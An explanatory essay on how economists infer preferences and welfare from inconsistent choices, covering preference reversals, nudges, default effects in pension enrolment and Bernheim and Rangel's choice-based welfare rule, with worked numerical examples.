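# Which of two inconsistent choices shows what a person prefers, and what this means for inferring values from behaviour

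## Two inconsistent choices and the question of which one counts

Economists usually judge how well a person is doing by that person's own preferences, which they usually infer from the person's choices. This method works as long as the choices are consistent. Since the 1950s, however, experimenters have found many cases in which people choose one option in one setting and the opposite option in another, though nothing that seems to matter to them has changed. A planner, meaning any outside party (such as a government, adviser or designer) who wants to give a person what the person prefers, then has conflicting evidence. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades over which of the two choices, if either, shows the preference, and they have not settled the question.

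### Reading preferences off choices

Nineteenth-century economists mostly thought that people preferred whichever option gave them more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should keep to rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts. Few economists fully accepted this definition, and many still think of a preference as a state of mind for which choice is only evidence. But they kept his technique of inferring a person's ranking of options by assuming that people choose what they prefer. A ranking inferred this way is called a revealed preference.

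Choices yield a ranking only if they are consistent. The ranking must be complete, meaning that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent. It must also be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The matching condition on choices is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which requires that a person who takes X from a set that also contains Y never takes Y and leaves X when both are in another set.

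Sensible people sometimes break this principle in ordinary situations. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a dinner guest, Erna, politely declines the last apple in the bowl and has nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. The presence of an orange she does not want therefore changes her choice between an apple and nothing. She cares about not taking the last piece of fruit, so the conflict disappears once the observer treats "the last apple" and "an apple with fruit left over" as different options. Whether two choices conflict depends on what the observer counts as the same option.

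Inferring welfare from preference requires further assumptions. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), the economist Bernheim lists three behind standard welfare economics, which are that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, that coherent and stable preferences govern those judgements, and that those preferences guide our choices. These assumptions are attractive in practice because they let economists replace what looks like a matter of opinion with a factual question. If a policy will lead a woman to eat a salad instead of a sandwich, the economist can ask which she would choose rather than whether the change is good for her. This method runs into trouble when her choice depends on how she is asked.

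### One choice and two prices

The best-known laboratory case uses a pair of bets. One such pair comes from Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, two economists who designed their experiments to discredit what psychologists had reported about such bets. The P-bet (P for probability) wins $4 with a chance of 35 in 36 and loses $1 otherwise. The $-bet wins $16 with a chance of 11 in 36 and loses $1.50 otherwise. The expected value of a bet, its average result over many plays, is nearly the same for both:

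- P-bet: (35 × $4 − 1 × $1) / 36 = $139 / 36, about $3.86
- $-bet: (11 × $16 − 25 × $1.50) / 36 = $138.50 / 36, about $3.85

Suppose an experimenter lets a person called Ruth play one of the two bets, and she picks the P-bet. The experimenter then asks what sum of money she would find exactly as good as each bet. She answers $3.70 for the P-bet and $5 for the $-bet. These prices are stated valuations, because she reports them, whereas in the first task she chose a bet to play. Choosing one option while putting the higher price on the other is called a preference reversal.

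Ruth's choice implies that she prefers the P-bet to the $-bet. Her prices imply that the $-bet is as good to her as $5 and the P-bet as good as $3.70, and she presumably prefers $5 to $3.70. If her preferences are transitive, she must then prefer the $-bet to the P-bet, which contradicts her choice.

The Weak Axiom gives the same result, but only with a further choice. If Ruth priced the bets honestly, she would take the $-bet over $4 in cash, and $4 in cash over the P-bet. Together with her original pick, that makes three choices from three different pairs, and since no pair occurs twice, they don't violate the axiom. But if she is offered all three options at once, any choice will violate it. Taking the P-bet contradicts her choice of $4 over the P-bet, taking the $-bet contradicts her original pick, and taking the cash contradicts her choice of the $-bet over $4.

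The usual argument that Ruth should mind her inconsistency is the money pump. Say she owns the $-bet. A dealer offers her the P-bet in exchange, and she accepts because she prefers it. He buys the P-bet from her for $3.70 and then sells her the $-bet for $5. She again holds the $-bet but is $1.30 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument assumes that Ruth is willing to buy at the same price at which she would sell. It also assumes that she will keep trading however much she has already lost, though a real person would probably stop after a round or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this second assumption as far from uncontroversial.

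Even if the money pump succeeds, it shows only that she must change her pick or at least one of her prices. She could close the loop by picking the $-bet, by pricing the P-bet above $5, or by pricing the $-bet below $3.70. Any of these changes would make her consistent, so a planner who knows only that she ought to be consistent has no reason to favour one of them. The expected values don't help either, because they differ by only about a cent and a half and nobody is obliged to value a bet at its average. Her pick looks cautious, while pricing the $-bet $1.15 above its average looks like the choice of someone who enjoys a long shot, and both tastes are reasonable.

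Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, discusses preference reversals alongside two other standard cases. In one, people who own a coffee mug ask a much higher price to sell it (their willingness to accept) than people without one offer to buy it (their willingness to pay). In the other, a worker saves little when young, then wishes in old age to have saved more. Oliver claims that in all three cases a third party cannot tell which response is accurate, and that neither or both may be.

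### Why "mistake" does not settle it

Bernheim points out that the common definitions of a mistake are circular, which is a problem for the natural reply that one of Ruth's two responses must be a mistake and the planner should ignore it. Analysts identify mistakes as choices that conflict with the person's true preference, the ranking that determines what is better for a person by that person's own standards. But they infer the true preference from the choices that are not mistakes.

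Two advisers could use this circular reasoning to reach opposite conclusions. The first holds that Ruth truly prefers the P-bet, as her pick shows, and that the $16 prize led her to price the $-bet too high. The second holds that she truly prefers the $-bet, as her prices show, and that fear of losing swayed her pick when she saw the two bets side by side. Each can explain away the evidence that the other relies on. More choices of the same two kinds will not settle the disagreement, because each adviser already has a rule for which kind to trust.

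Sometimes the planner can reject one of the choices without any theory of what the person really wants. If Ruth had misread "11 in 36" as "11 in 12", either adviser could reject her $5 price because she would have been pricing a different bet. But in this example she read the odds correctly both times, and such bets interest experimenters because even people who seem to understand them choose inconsistently.

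Talking about a person's "true preference" also assumes that the person has one. Bernheim distinguishes three accounts of someone who chooses inconsistently. In the first, the person has one ranking and acts on it imperfectly, so at least one of Ruth's responses misrepresents her ranking. In the second, the person has several rankings, which coexist or alternate, and each response may accurately reflect a different one. In the third, which he finds the most plausible, the person has no overall ranking until asked a question, and then weighs the good and bad sides of each option on the spot, with weights that can shift with the question. If that is right, Ruth had no prior ranking of the two bets that either response could misrepresent. Her pick and her prices are the same under all three accounts, so the planner cannot use them to determine which is true.

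### Three values and why two of them collide

If the choices themselves do not settle which one counts, the planner has to bring in something else. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that economists who claim to infer welfare from inconsistent behaviour already do this, and should say openly which values they are relying on. The paper provides a small formal language for stating those values.

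In Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's framework, a theorist sorts the properties of each option into three sets, which can overlap in any pattern: those that influence the choice (M), those the person is aware of (K), and those that bear on which option is better for the person (R). In their example, a voter considers a politician called Smith. Smith's political programme is in all three sets. His inflated visibility on social media is in M alone, because it sways the voter, who neither notices it nor, in the theorist's opinion, has any reason to care about it. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev call the properties in M but outside R the context. Most economists use the word "frame" for a feature of the situation that changes the choice but is assumed not to change what is good for the person.

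The words "by assumption" carry a good deal of weight here. It is the theorist who decides what goes into R, and the person might disagree. In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of one group chose a health programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people over a gamble with the same average result. In another group, who read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, only 22% chose it. The theorist calls the wording a frame because the outcomes are identical. That is reasonable, but it is still a judgement about what people ought to care about. (The two groups also consisted of different people, so the experiment shows that wording moves choices without showing any one person choosing both ways. Ruth's case is cleaner in this respect.)

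Cᵧ denotes the person's ranking of options as shown by choice in context γ, and ≻ᵧ denotes the ranking that measures the person's welfare in that context. Observers can see only Cᵧ. Three values offer ways to infer ≻ᵧ from it.

- Normative individualism ties welfare to the person's own choices. It has two parts: x ≻ᵧ y only if there is at least one context in which the person chooses x over y; and x ≻ᵧ y if the person chooses x over y in every context.
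- Normative context-independence requires that welfare stay put when the frame changes: for any two contexts 1 and 2, ≻₁ = ≻₂.
- Consumer sovereignty makes the person the judge of the matter every time: in every context γ, Cᵧ = ≻ᵧ.

The three never conflict as long as choices do not vary with context. The person then makes the same choice between any two options in every context, so the second part of normative individualism determines the welfare ranking of those options. That ranking matches the person's choices and is the same in all contexts. This is why standard welfare economics could work without anyone deciding which value it rested on.

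The agreement ends with Ruth. Let x be the P-bet and y the $-bet, let context 1 be the task of picking and context 2 the task of pricing, and read her prices as a ranking. Then x C₁ y and y C₂ x, so consumer sovereignty implies x ≻₁ y and y ≻₂ x. Normative context-independence requires ≻₁ and ≻₂ to be the same ranking, but no ranking can put the P-bet both strictly above and strictly below the $-bet. A planner who wants a verdict on the two bets therefore has to give up either consumer sovereignty or normative context-independence. Normative individualism doesn't settle which bet is better for Ruth. She ranks each bet first in exactly one context, so a welfare ranking in either direction satisfies it.

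Erna's approach offers an apparent way out. The planner could say that "the P-bet when picking" and "the P-bet when pricing" are different options, in which case Ruth never contradicted herself. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev note that anyone who holds to consumer sovereignty ends up doing this, because they have to count every influence on choice as a relevant property. Separating the options this way is clearly right for the last apple. But if the planner treated every difference in the situation as making a different option, no pattern of choice could ever count as inconsistent, and the planner could learn nothing from Ruth's choices in the laboratory about what she wants in any other setting.

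### What each of the four main views gives up

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev use the three values to classify the main positions in the literature. For the four that have drawn most of the debate, the result is roughly this:

| View | Normative individualism | Normative context-independence | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes hide a true preference | intended, but doubtful | kept | given up |
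| Only uncontradicted choices count | kept | kept where choices agree | kept where choices agree |
| Neither choice is the wrong one | kept | given up | kept |
| Experience decides | intended, but doubtful | given up | given up |

Supporters of the first view try to remove the errors from behaviour and satisfy the preference ranking that remains. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), a critique by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, named this strategy "preference purification", a term borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The strategy gives up consumer sovereignty, since it must disregard either Ruth's pick or her prices. It is also doubtful that it preserves normative individualism, because the planner has to decide which influences on Ruth were irrelevant and may end up following their own idea of what she cares about.

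The second view is Bernheim's, developed with Antonio Rangel. It avoids the conflict by leaving two options unranked when choices that deserve respect favour each of them. The ranking is therefore incomplete, and Ruth's planner gets no answer about these two bets, though perhaps plenty about others. The third view, which Robert Sugden has worked out most fully, accepts each of her responses in its own setting and does not rely on a stable measure of her welfare. Sugden's planner would give her more options and let her choose.

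On the fourth view, what counts is how things feel to the person as they happen, whatever the person chose. In *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, the working paper that preceded their article, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) described this view as keeping normative context-independence and openly rejecting normative individualism. By 2026 they described it as merely failing to secure normative individualism and as giving up context-independence, because the same person may enjoy ice cream more than a doughnut in summer and the doughnut more in winter. On either description, the view does not preserve consumer sovereignty, because a record of someone's pleasures can favour an option that the person would turn down.

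Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a criterion they call consumer autonomy. It weakens consumer sovereignty by counting a choice as the measure of welfare only if the person is aware of all the irrelevant features that influenced it. This would disqualify the vote for Smith, since the voter doesn't know that social media swayed him. It helps much less with Ruth, who knows whether she is picking a bet or pricing one, so both of her responses pass.

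## The view that mistakes hide a true preference

Some economists think that mistakes hide a true preference, and that a planner who understands how people go wrong can work out which of Ruth's responses to disregard. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this view popular through their work on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. They judge a choice by what the person would choose with complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and full self-control. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) wants regulators to respect people's choices about their own lives, "but only if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from behavioral biases".

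The view is most persuasive in ordinary cases. Sunstein describes a man called Jerry Lancaster, who is overweight and would like to diet, but who orders high-calorie lunches without knowing how many calories they contain. Another of his characters, Pamela Harston, knows that she is eligible for a tax credit and has been meaning for a long time to apply next month. A planner who prints the calories on the menu, or shortens the form, doesn't need an opinion about how either of them should live. Lancaster already wants to lose weight and Harston already wants the money, so it would be odd to insist that his lunches and her delay show what they prefer. (Sunstein himself goes further, and would sometimes let regulators override even an informed and unbiased choice that makes a person's life go badly. That claim rests on a theory of the good life rather than on the person's own preferences.)

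Ruth has not stated any goal that one of her responses defeats. Critics doubt that she has an inner rational agent whose preferences her errors conceal, but even a planner who believes in one faces the circularity that Bernheim pointed out. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a way to avoid this circularity. *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) credits them with first stressing that choices can reveal a person's mistakes as well as preferences, provided the observer has a theory of how the person decides.

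Suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times, and a gambler chooses a bet that pays $10 if the next flip is tails over one that pays $11 if it is heads. Both bets are equally likely to pay, so no attitude to risk explains why he chose the smaller prize. He probably thinks that tails is due. The planner can detect this error from behaviour by assuming only that the gambler likes money and doesn't care which side of the coin earns it. But Ruth's two bets differ in risk, so assumptions this weak can't show that either of her responses was a mistake.

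In *How are preferences revealed?* (2008), John Beshears and three co-authors say they expect choices to diverge from a person's real interests when the person chooses passively, when the options are complex or unfamiliar, when a third party is marketing one of them, and when the costs and benefits fall at different times. They suggest combining several kinds of evidence about what the person really wants, such as the choices people make when they have to decide actively or after long experience. Knowing these circumstances helps a planner predict where errors are likely, but to correct a choice, the planner also needs to know the size and direction of the error.

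### Modelling the error and subtracting it

The planner first writes down a decision procedure, a rule for how a person's values and errors produce behaviour. In the simplest version, a person who truly values something at v acts as if its value were v − b, where b is the error. The planner then estimates b and adds it back. If a woman will pay $3 for something and the planner estimates she undervalues it by $2, the planner treats it as worth $5 to her.

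The arithmetic is simple, but nobody can observe v, so the planner needs a situation in which b is plausibly zero. Glenn Harrison and Don Ross look for it in the laboratory, where they think people face fewer distractions. They give someone a series of simple choices between lotteries and find the risk preferences that best fit those choices. They consider expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, and a more flexible version in which the weights also depend on how an outcome ranks among the others. They then use the fitted preferences to judge the same person's choices elsewhere, such as buying insurance.

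Suppose a man's laboratory choices fit a utility function equal to the square root of his money. He has $100 and a 10% chance of losing $64, which would leave him with $36.

- Utility without insurance: 0.9 × √100 + 0.1 × √36 = 9.6
- The certain sum that gives the same utility: 9.6² = $92.16
- The most that full insurance is worth to him: $100 − $92.16 = $7.84

If he buys insurance for $7, the theorist records a gain of $0.84. If he buys it for $9, the theorist records an error that cost him $1.16, even though he chose it freely.

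Harrison and Ross follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating a preference as something that observers attribute to a person to make sense of what the person does, so they don't claim to have found one inside the person's head. They also picture the theorist as a consultant whose client has agreed to take advice, which makes overriding the client's choices easier to defend. But their method works only if the person's laboratory choices form a well-ordered ranking, and preference reversals are a laboratory finding. The theorist would still have to decide whether to fit the model to Ruth's picks or to her prices.

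### What light-bulb buyers chose after learning the cost

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, looked instead for an error-free choice just after the buyer has learned the relevant facts. They studied compact fluorescent lamps (CFLs), then the main energy-saving alternative to incandescent bulbs. A CFL saved about $5 a year, yet in 2010 Americans had installed them in only 28% of the household sockets that could take them. Perhaps people disliked CFLs, or didn't know or think about the savings. Several governments had already banned traditional incandescents, partly on the theory that buyers were making a mistake.

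In the main experiment, 1,533 members of a nationally representative online panel each had $10 to spend on light bulbs. Most first chose between one CFL and a pack of four incandescents at 15 different pairs of prices. The prices at which a participant switched showed her relative willingness to pay, meaning how much more she would pay for the CFL than for the incandescents. The treatment group then read and heard that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a CFL, including bulbs and electricity, and answered a quiz question about the difference. The control group learned facts about light bulbs that were irrelevant to the choice. Everyone then chose at the same 15 pairs of prices, and the experimenters carried out one of each participant's choices.

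The information raised relative willingness to pay by an average of $2.30; the average beforehand was $2.90. At equal prices, about 77% of the informed participants chose the CFL, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. If the information's only effect was to remove the error, a participant's later valuation is v, her earlier one is v − b, and the rise is b.

Allcott and Taubinsky used these estimates to evaluate policies. In their data, a $1 subsidy would lead buyers of 12.6% of packages to switch from incandescents to CFLs. Before they had the information, these buyers valued the CFL at about $0.50 less than the incandescent, so by their initial valuations switching makes them worse off. But they had undervalued the CFL by $2.11 on average, so by their corrected valuations they gain $1.61. Spread over all packages sold, that is a gain of about $0.20 per package. Allcott and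 Taubinsky repeated the calculation for larger subsidies and found that the best one was about $3. They also found that banning incandescents would cost buyers $0.44 per package, because many people still wanted incandescents after learning what they cost to run.

The estimate for the ban depends heavily on a small group. About 4% of packages went to people who chose incandescents at every price, so the experiment could not measure how strongly they preferred them. Allcott and Taubinsky set that preference at $15, based on what participants at either extreme said when asked for a hypothetical price. This group accounts for a loss of $0.57 per package, and without it the ban would produce a small net gain. The ban still produces a net loss if the figure is $12 or $20, but that result depends on valuations that no real choice supports.

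Allcott and Taubinsky assume that the information was a "pure nudge", meaning that it informed everybody, drew their full attention to energy costs and had no other effect. They say this assumption is perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach, and it could fail in either direction.

The information might have done more than remove an error. Some participants might have bought CFLs because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. To check, Allcott and Taubinsky also told part of the treatment group about the drawbacks of CFLs, such as their mercury content and slow warm-up. The effect hardly changed, which is good evidence against this explanation. But spending several minutes on running costs might still have led people to give money more weight, relative to the quality of the light, than they would on reflection.

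The information might also have done too little. Only about 30% of the treatment group gave the right figure for the savings afterwards, and the effect on those participants was about a third larger. People might also neglect any benefit that arrives as a stream of small savings, even when someone has added it up for them. Allcott and Taubinsky noticed that a suspiciously large number of informed participants valued the two packages almost equally. In one alternative calculation, they assumed that this kind of neglect explained the cluster. That assumption changed the estimated effect of the ban from a loss of $0.44 per package to a gain of $1.22, using the same data on participants' choices.

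A second experiment, in four large home improvement stores, raises the same difficulty. Research assistants gave 1,087 shoppers a short survey and showed a randomly selected half of them the energy costs of the bulbs they planned to buy. This changed the market share of CFLs by only 0.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Allcott and Taubinsky suggest that the stores' own displays may already have informed the shoppers, leaving little error to correct. They also suggest that shoppers in a busy aisle may have found it harder to absorb and use the information, in which case the error survived. On the first explanation, a shopper's ordinary purchase already reflects her true preference, but on the second it may not, and the planner cannot tell from the sales figures which explanation is right.

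### What defaults reveal about a population

Sometimes no version of a choice seems likely to be free of error. An employer can enrol new workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, or leave them out unless they opt in, and neither default obviously reveals workers' true preferences. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out how much a planner can still learn about those preferences.

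Suppose an employer assigns each new worker at random to one of the two systems. Of those who must opt in, 40% enrol. Of those who must opt out, 90% stay enrolled. Random assignment means that the two groups contain roughly the same mix of people, so the default must have caused the difference. Suppose also that nobody defies the default, meaning that nobody would enrol if it required action but leave if enrolment were automatic. Then the workforce divides like this:

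- 40% always enrol, because anyone who takes the trouble to opt in would also stay in.
- 10% never enrol, because anyone who takes the trouble to opt out would also fail to opt in.
- 50% follow the default, whichever it is.

Goldin and Reck assume that people who would choose the same way under both defaults prefer what they choose. These consistent workers make up half the workforce, and 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 80% of them prefer enrolment. The planner can calculate this without seeing anyone choose twice or knowing which workers are consistent.

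Let q be the unknown share of default-followers who prefer enrolment. The share of all workers who prefer it is then 0.40 + 0.50 × q, which is 40% if q is 0 and 90% if q is 1. These limits are the two enrolment rates, so the planner knows less about how many workers prefer enrolment when the default sways more people.

Even this wide range depends on the assumption that nobody defies the default. If up to 10% of workers do, the share who prefer enrolment could be from 30% to 100%. In some cases, most people could choose the same option under either default even though most prefer the other one.

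The assumption about consistent workers matters more, because a person can make the same mistake under both defaults. Someone who always puts today's spending ahead of retirement will stay out of the plan whether or not enrolment is automatic. Goldin and Reck's method removes only the effect of the default, so it counts that choice as a preference for staying out. Goldin and Reck acknowledge this limit, and Sunstein likewise notes that people whom the default doesn't sway may still harm themselves through shortsightedness or unrealistic optimism.

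To narrow the range, the planner has to assume something about how following the default relates to what people prefer. The simplest assumption is that the two are unrelated. In that case 80% of the default-followers prefer enrolment, the same share as among the consistent workers and so in the whole workforce. But people have more reason to fill in a form when they have more to gain from it. If workers who want a pension tend to want it badly, while those who would rather have the cash don't mind much either way, the workers who want a pension will be over-represented among the consistent ones. The share of the whole workforce that prefers enrolment will then be below 80%.

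Goldin and Reck applied their method to an American health care and insurance company that switched from opt-in to opt-out enrolment in April 1998. Of the employees hired before the change, 49.1% enrolled, compared with 85.9% of those hired after it. About 63% of employees were therefore consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The table gives their estimates for all employees. Each row from the third onwards adds a different assumption to the one in the second row.

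| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Some employees may defy the default | 35.0% to 100% |
| Nobody defies the default | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Consistent employees are at least as likely as the others to prefer enrolment | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Default-followers have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% |
| The same, but only among employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
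| Within such groups, employees follow the default when they have little at stake | 69.2% |

The single figures in the last three rows are fairly close together, which is reassuring for an employer who only wants to know whether most employees would like a pension. But their precision comes from the assumptions, and there is some evidence about which of these to trust. In groups of employees where more people were consistent, more of the consistent people also preferred enrolment. Goldin and Reck take this as a sign that preferences and consistency are related. This counts against the figure of 77.7% and makes the range from 49.1% to 77.7% more credible, though the pattern is across groups and might not hold within them.

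An experiment could narrow the range further. Suppose the employer in the imaginary case gives some workers, chosen at random, a much shorter form. Among them, 45% enrol when they have to opt in, and 75% stay enrolled when enrolment is the default. The share who follow the default falls from 50% to 30% of the workforce. The 20% who now choose for themselves include 5% of the workforce who always enrol and 15% who never do, so only a quarter of this group prefer enrolment, compared with 80% of those who were consistent all along. The range for the whole workforce narrows to between 45% and 75%. Goldin and Reck call a change like the shorter form a decision quality instrument. It works only if it changes how easily people act on their preferences and not the preferences themselves.

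None of this reveals what a particular default-follower wants. Suppose a worker called Daniel stayed enrolled when enrolment was the default, as 90% of workers did. Of all workers, 40% would have enrolled anyway and 50% were following the default. If Daniel was following the default, he would have stayed enrolled whether or not he wanted a pension. Moving him to the other default would show at most that he is a follower. Even if the planner learned that 80% of followers want a pension, the planner would know only that Daniel, if he is a follower, probably wants one, and one follower in five would still be in a plan they would rather not have joined. On Goldin and Reck's assumptions, a single choice reveals a person's preference only if it goes against the default.

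This is enough for an employer who has to set one default for everybody. But an adviser to Daniel, or Ruth's planner, needs to know what one particular person prefers, and pooling many people's choices doesn't show this.

### What a planner must know before intervening

Benkert and Netzer ask whether a planner could do better by watching one person make many choices under many frames. They assume that the planner already knows the person's decision procedure exactly. This is a strong assumption, because a theorem in machine learning suggests that the procedure can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The planner finds every true preference that could have produced the observed choices, and recommends a frame only if it does at least as well as the others under all of those preferences.

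Whether this succeeds depends on the procedure. A shopper choosing among four products, a, b, c and d, might truly rank them c, a, b, d from best to worst. In one version of the example, she is satisfied with either of her top two products and takes whichever is listed first. If the list is alphabetical, she takes a whenever it is available, even when she could have had c. If the list puts c before a, she takes c. The order always decides between a and c, so her choices can never show which she prefers, and the planner would need to know that to choose the best order.

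In another version, the shopper searches online and sees two products on the first page of results and two on the second. She takes the better available product on the first page, and turns to the second page only if neither product on the first is available. When a and b are on the first page, her choices show that she prefers a to b and c to d. When a and d are on the first page, they show that she prefers a to d and c to b. The planner can conclude that a and c are her two favourites and put them on the first page. This is the best possible arrangement, although the planner still doesn't know which of the two she likes more.

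The two shoppers make similar mistakes, and a planner might struggle to tell them apart in practice. But two observations are enough for the planner if the shopper searches page by page, while no number of observations would help if the shopper is easily satisfied. Benkert and Netzer prove that the same is true of people who simply take whichever of two options is the default, so no record of their choices can show that one default is better for them than the other. Goldin and Reck can learn more only because they combine the choices of many people, some of whom resist the default. Even when a planner can learn the preference in principle, it may take an impractical number of observations. Some decision procedures may require as many observations as there are possible rankings of the options, which is 24 for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten.

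Manski and Sheshinski (2024), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, consider a planner who wants to maximise the total welfare of a varied population. They measure a policy by its regret, which is the welfare people lose compared with everyone getting the option that is best for them. To calculate regret, the planner multiplies the loss from each option by the chance that a given kind of person ends up with it, then adds up the results across the population. The planner therefore has to know how preferences are distributed, how strong they are, and how likely people with each set of preferences are to choose each option.

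The pension example shows how demanding this is. The consistent workers get what they want under either default, so all the regret comes from the 50% who follow it. Let g be what a worker who wants a pension loses by not having one, and let l be what a worker who doesn't want one loses by being enrolled. Leaving aside the effort of filling in forms, the regret per worker is:

- Opting in as the system: 0.50 × q × g
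- Opting out as the system: 0.50 × (1 − q) × l

Suppose 60% of followers want a pension, so q is 0.6. If g and l are equal, automatic enrolment is better, since its regret is 0.2g, compared with 0.3g for opt-in enrolment. But if unwanted enrolment does twice as much harm as missing out, the regret from automatic enrolment rises to 0.4g and the employer should make people opt in. So knowing what most followers want is not enough to choose the default. The two enrolment rates are consistent with any q between 0 and 1, and on their own they don't determine g or l.

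Manski and Sheshinski remark that the mental process behind an error makes no difference to this calculation, and Allcott and Taubinsky say much the same about their subsidy. This is true once the planner has the numbers, but the planner may need to know the mental process to get them, as Benkert and Netzer's two shoppers show.

Manski and Sheshinski conclude that the required knowledge is "rarely available". Even a randomised trial of two medical treatments can show only which does better on average, not what doctors and patients would have chosen if left alone, so it can't settle whether requiring the better treatment would improve on letting them decide. They advise planners to stop trying to find the optimal policy from convenient assumptions and to use rules designed for partial knowledge, such as choosing the policy whose worst possible regret is smallest.

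For the pension plan, if g and l are equal and q could be anything, the worst case is 0.5g under either default, so the defaults tie under the rule. If the employer accepts that followers are no more likely than consistent workers to want a pension, q is at most 0.8. The worst case then falls to 0.4g for opting in but stays at 0.5g for opting out, so the rule selects opting in. With the same data, an employer who thought q was probably above one half and wanted the best result on average would choose automatic enrolment.

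## The view that only uncontradicted choices count

Benkert and Netzer's planner had to know a person's decision procedure before recommending anything. Bernheim thinks planners will rarely know that much, and he adds that even a perfect model of behaviour can leave open what is good for someone. Suppose a shopper called Norman behaves exactly as if he ruled out every product that scores too low on one scale and then took the remaining product that scores highest on another. One economist says the first scale measures quality and the second how eye-catching a product is, so Norman takes the most eye-catching product that is good enough. A colleague says the scales are the other way round, so Norman takes the best product that is eye-catching enough. The two economists predict all the same purchases but disagree about which ones serve him well.

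Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without a theory of what lies behind choices. They suggest that choices can guide a planner "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". Their planner follows a person's choices when they agree and draws no conclusion when they conflict.

Bernheim (2008) gave two reasons for this deference in his lecture *Behavioral Welfare Economics*. The first is that choice is a good guide to well-being. If a man always takes A over B, and nobody can get him to take B without misleading, confusing or coercing him, he is probably better off with A. The second, which Bernheim says appeals to libertarians, is that people have a right to decide about their own lives whether or not they decide well.

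### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation by the options available and the frame in which the person chooses. The planner first decides which situations to take guidance from. For now, suppose that all of them count. Then x is better than y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. They call P* the unambiguous choice relation. It depends on choices from larger sets as well as from pairs.

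Suppose Ruth can also have $4.50 in cash, a sum that lies between her prices for the two bets. The experimenter offers her each pair of options and then all three together:

- P-bet or $-bet: she takes the P-bet.
- $-bet or $4.50: she takes the $-bet.
- $4.50 or P-bet: she takes the $4.50.
- All three: she takes the P-bet.

Her choices from the pairs form a cycle, but P* does not. P* ranks the P-bet above the $-bet because she never takes the $-bet when the P-bet is available. It ranks the $-bet above the cash because she never takes the cash when the $-bet is available. It does not rank the P-bet against the cash, because she took the cash over the P-bet in one situation and the P-bet over the cash in another.

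The same reasoning shows that P* can never contain a circle, in which each option is better than the next and the last is better than the first. If there were such a circle, the person could be offered all of its options at once. Whichever one she took, another option in the circle would be better. But that would mean she never takes the option she took when the better one is available, which is a contradiction.

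This proof relies on knowing what she would take from the full set. If the planner had seen only Ruth's choices from pairs, each option would look worse than one of the others and there would be no best one. Her choice from all three breaks the circle, and a different choice would have broken it elsewhere:

| What Ruth takes from all three | Comparisons that remain | Comparison that drops out |
|---|---|---|
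| P-bet | P-bet over $-bet, $-bet over cash | cash over P-bet |
| $-bet | $-bet over cash, cash over P-bet | P-bet over $-bet |
| Cash | cash over P-bet, P-bet over $-bet | $-bet over cash |

P* need not be transitive. In Ruth's case, it ranks the P-bet above the $-bet and the $-bet above the cash, but it doesn't rank the P-bet above the cash. A planner who can offer all three can still recommend the P-bet, because P* ranks nothing above it. But a planner who has only the P-bet and the cash gets no guidance from P*, even though Ruth chose the cash from that pair.

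That seems odd, but Bernheim and Rangel defend it with an example based on an experiment with jam. A shopper takes strawberry jam whenever the shelf holds only one other flavour, but takes nothing when it holds thirty. Perhaps taking nothing is best for him, since that is what he does when he has the most to choose from. Or perhaps the strawberry jam is best, since he takes it whenever the decision is easy. His choices are compatible with both claims, so Bernheim and Rangel don't rule out either.

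So far Ruth has only picked options. Suppose the planner also counts her prices as choices made in a second frame, as they would be if she really had to trade at them. In that frame the $-bet comes first at $5, the cash second at $4.50 and the P-bet last at $3.70. Ruth now ranks the $-bet above the P-bet in one frame and below it in the other, so the planner has to discard that comparison too. That leaves only her ranking of the $-bet above the cash. The planner knows not to give Ruth $4.50 when she could have the $-bet, but still can't tell which bet she should get.

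### Why Bernheim and Rangel settle on this rule

Bernheim and Rangel prove that any rule that ranks more options than P* would contradict some of the person's choices. If a rule ranks x above y when P* does not, the person must have chosen y in some situation where x was available, and the rule implies that this choice was a mistake.

Bernheim later turned this into a proof that P* is the only rule for measuring welfare that meets three requirements. The rule must never rank options in a circle, it must rank x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and it must never count as a mistake a choice that the planner has agreed to take guidance from. He includes the last requirement because the planner should already have removed every choice that the evidence shows to be mistaken. The proof is sound, but anyone who believes in a hidden true preference will reject the last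 requirement, because they think one of Ruth's responses may be wrong even if nobody can find evidence against it.

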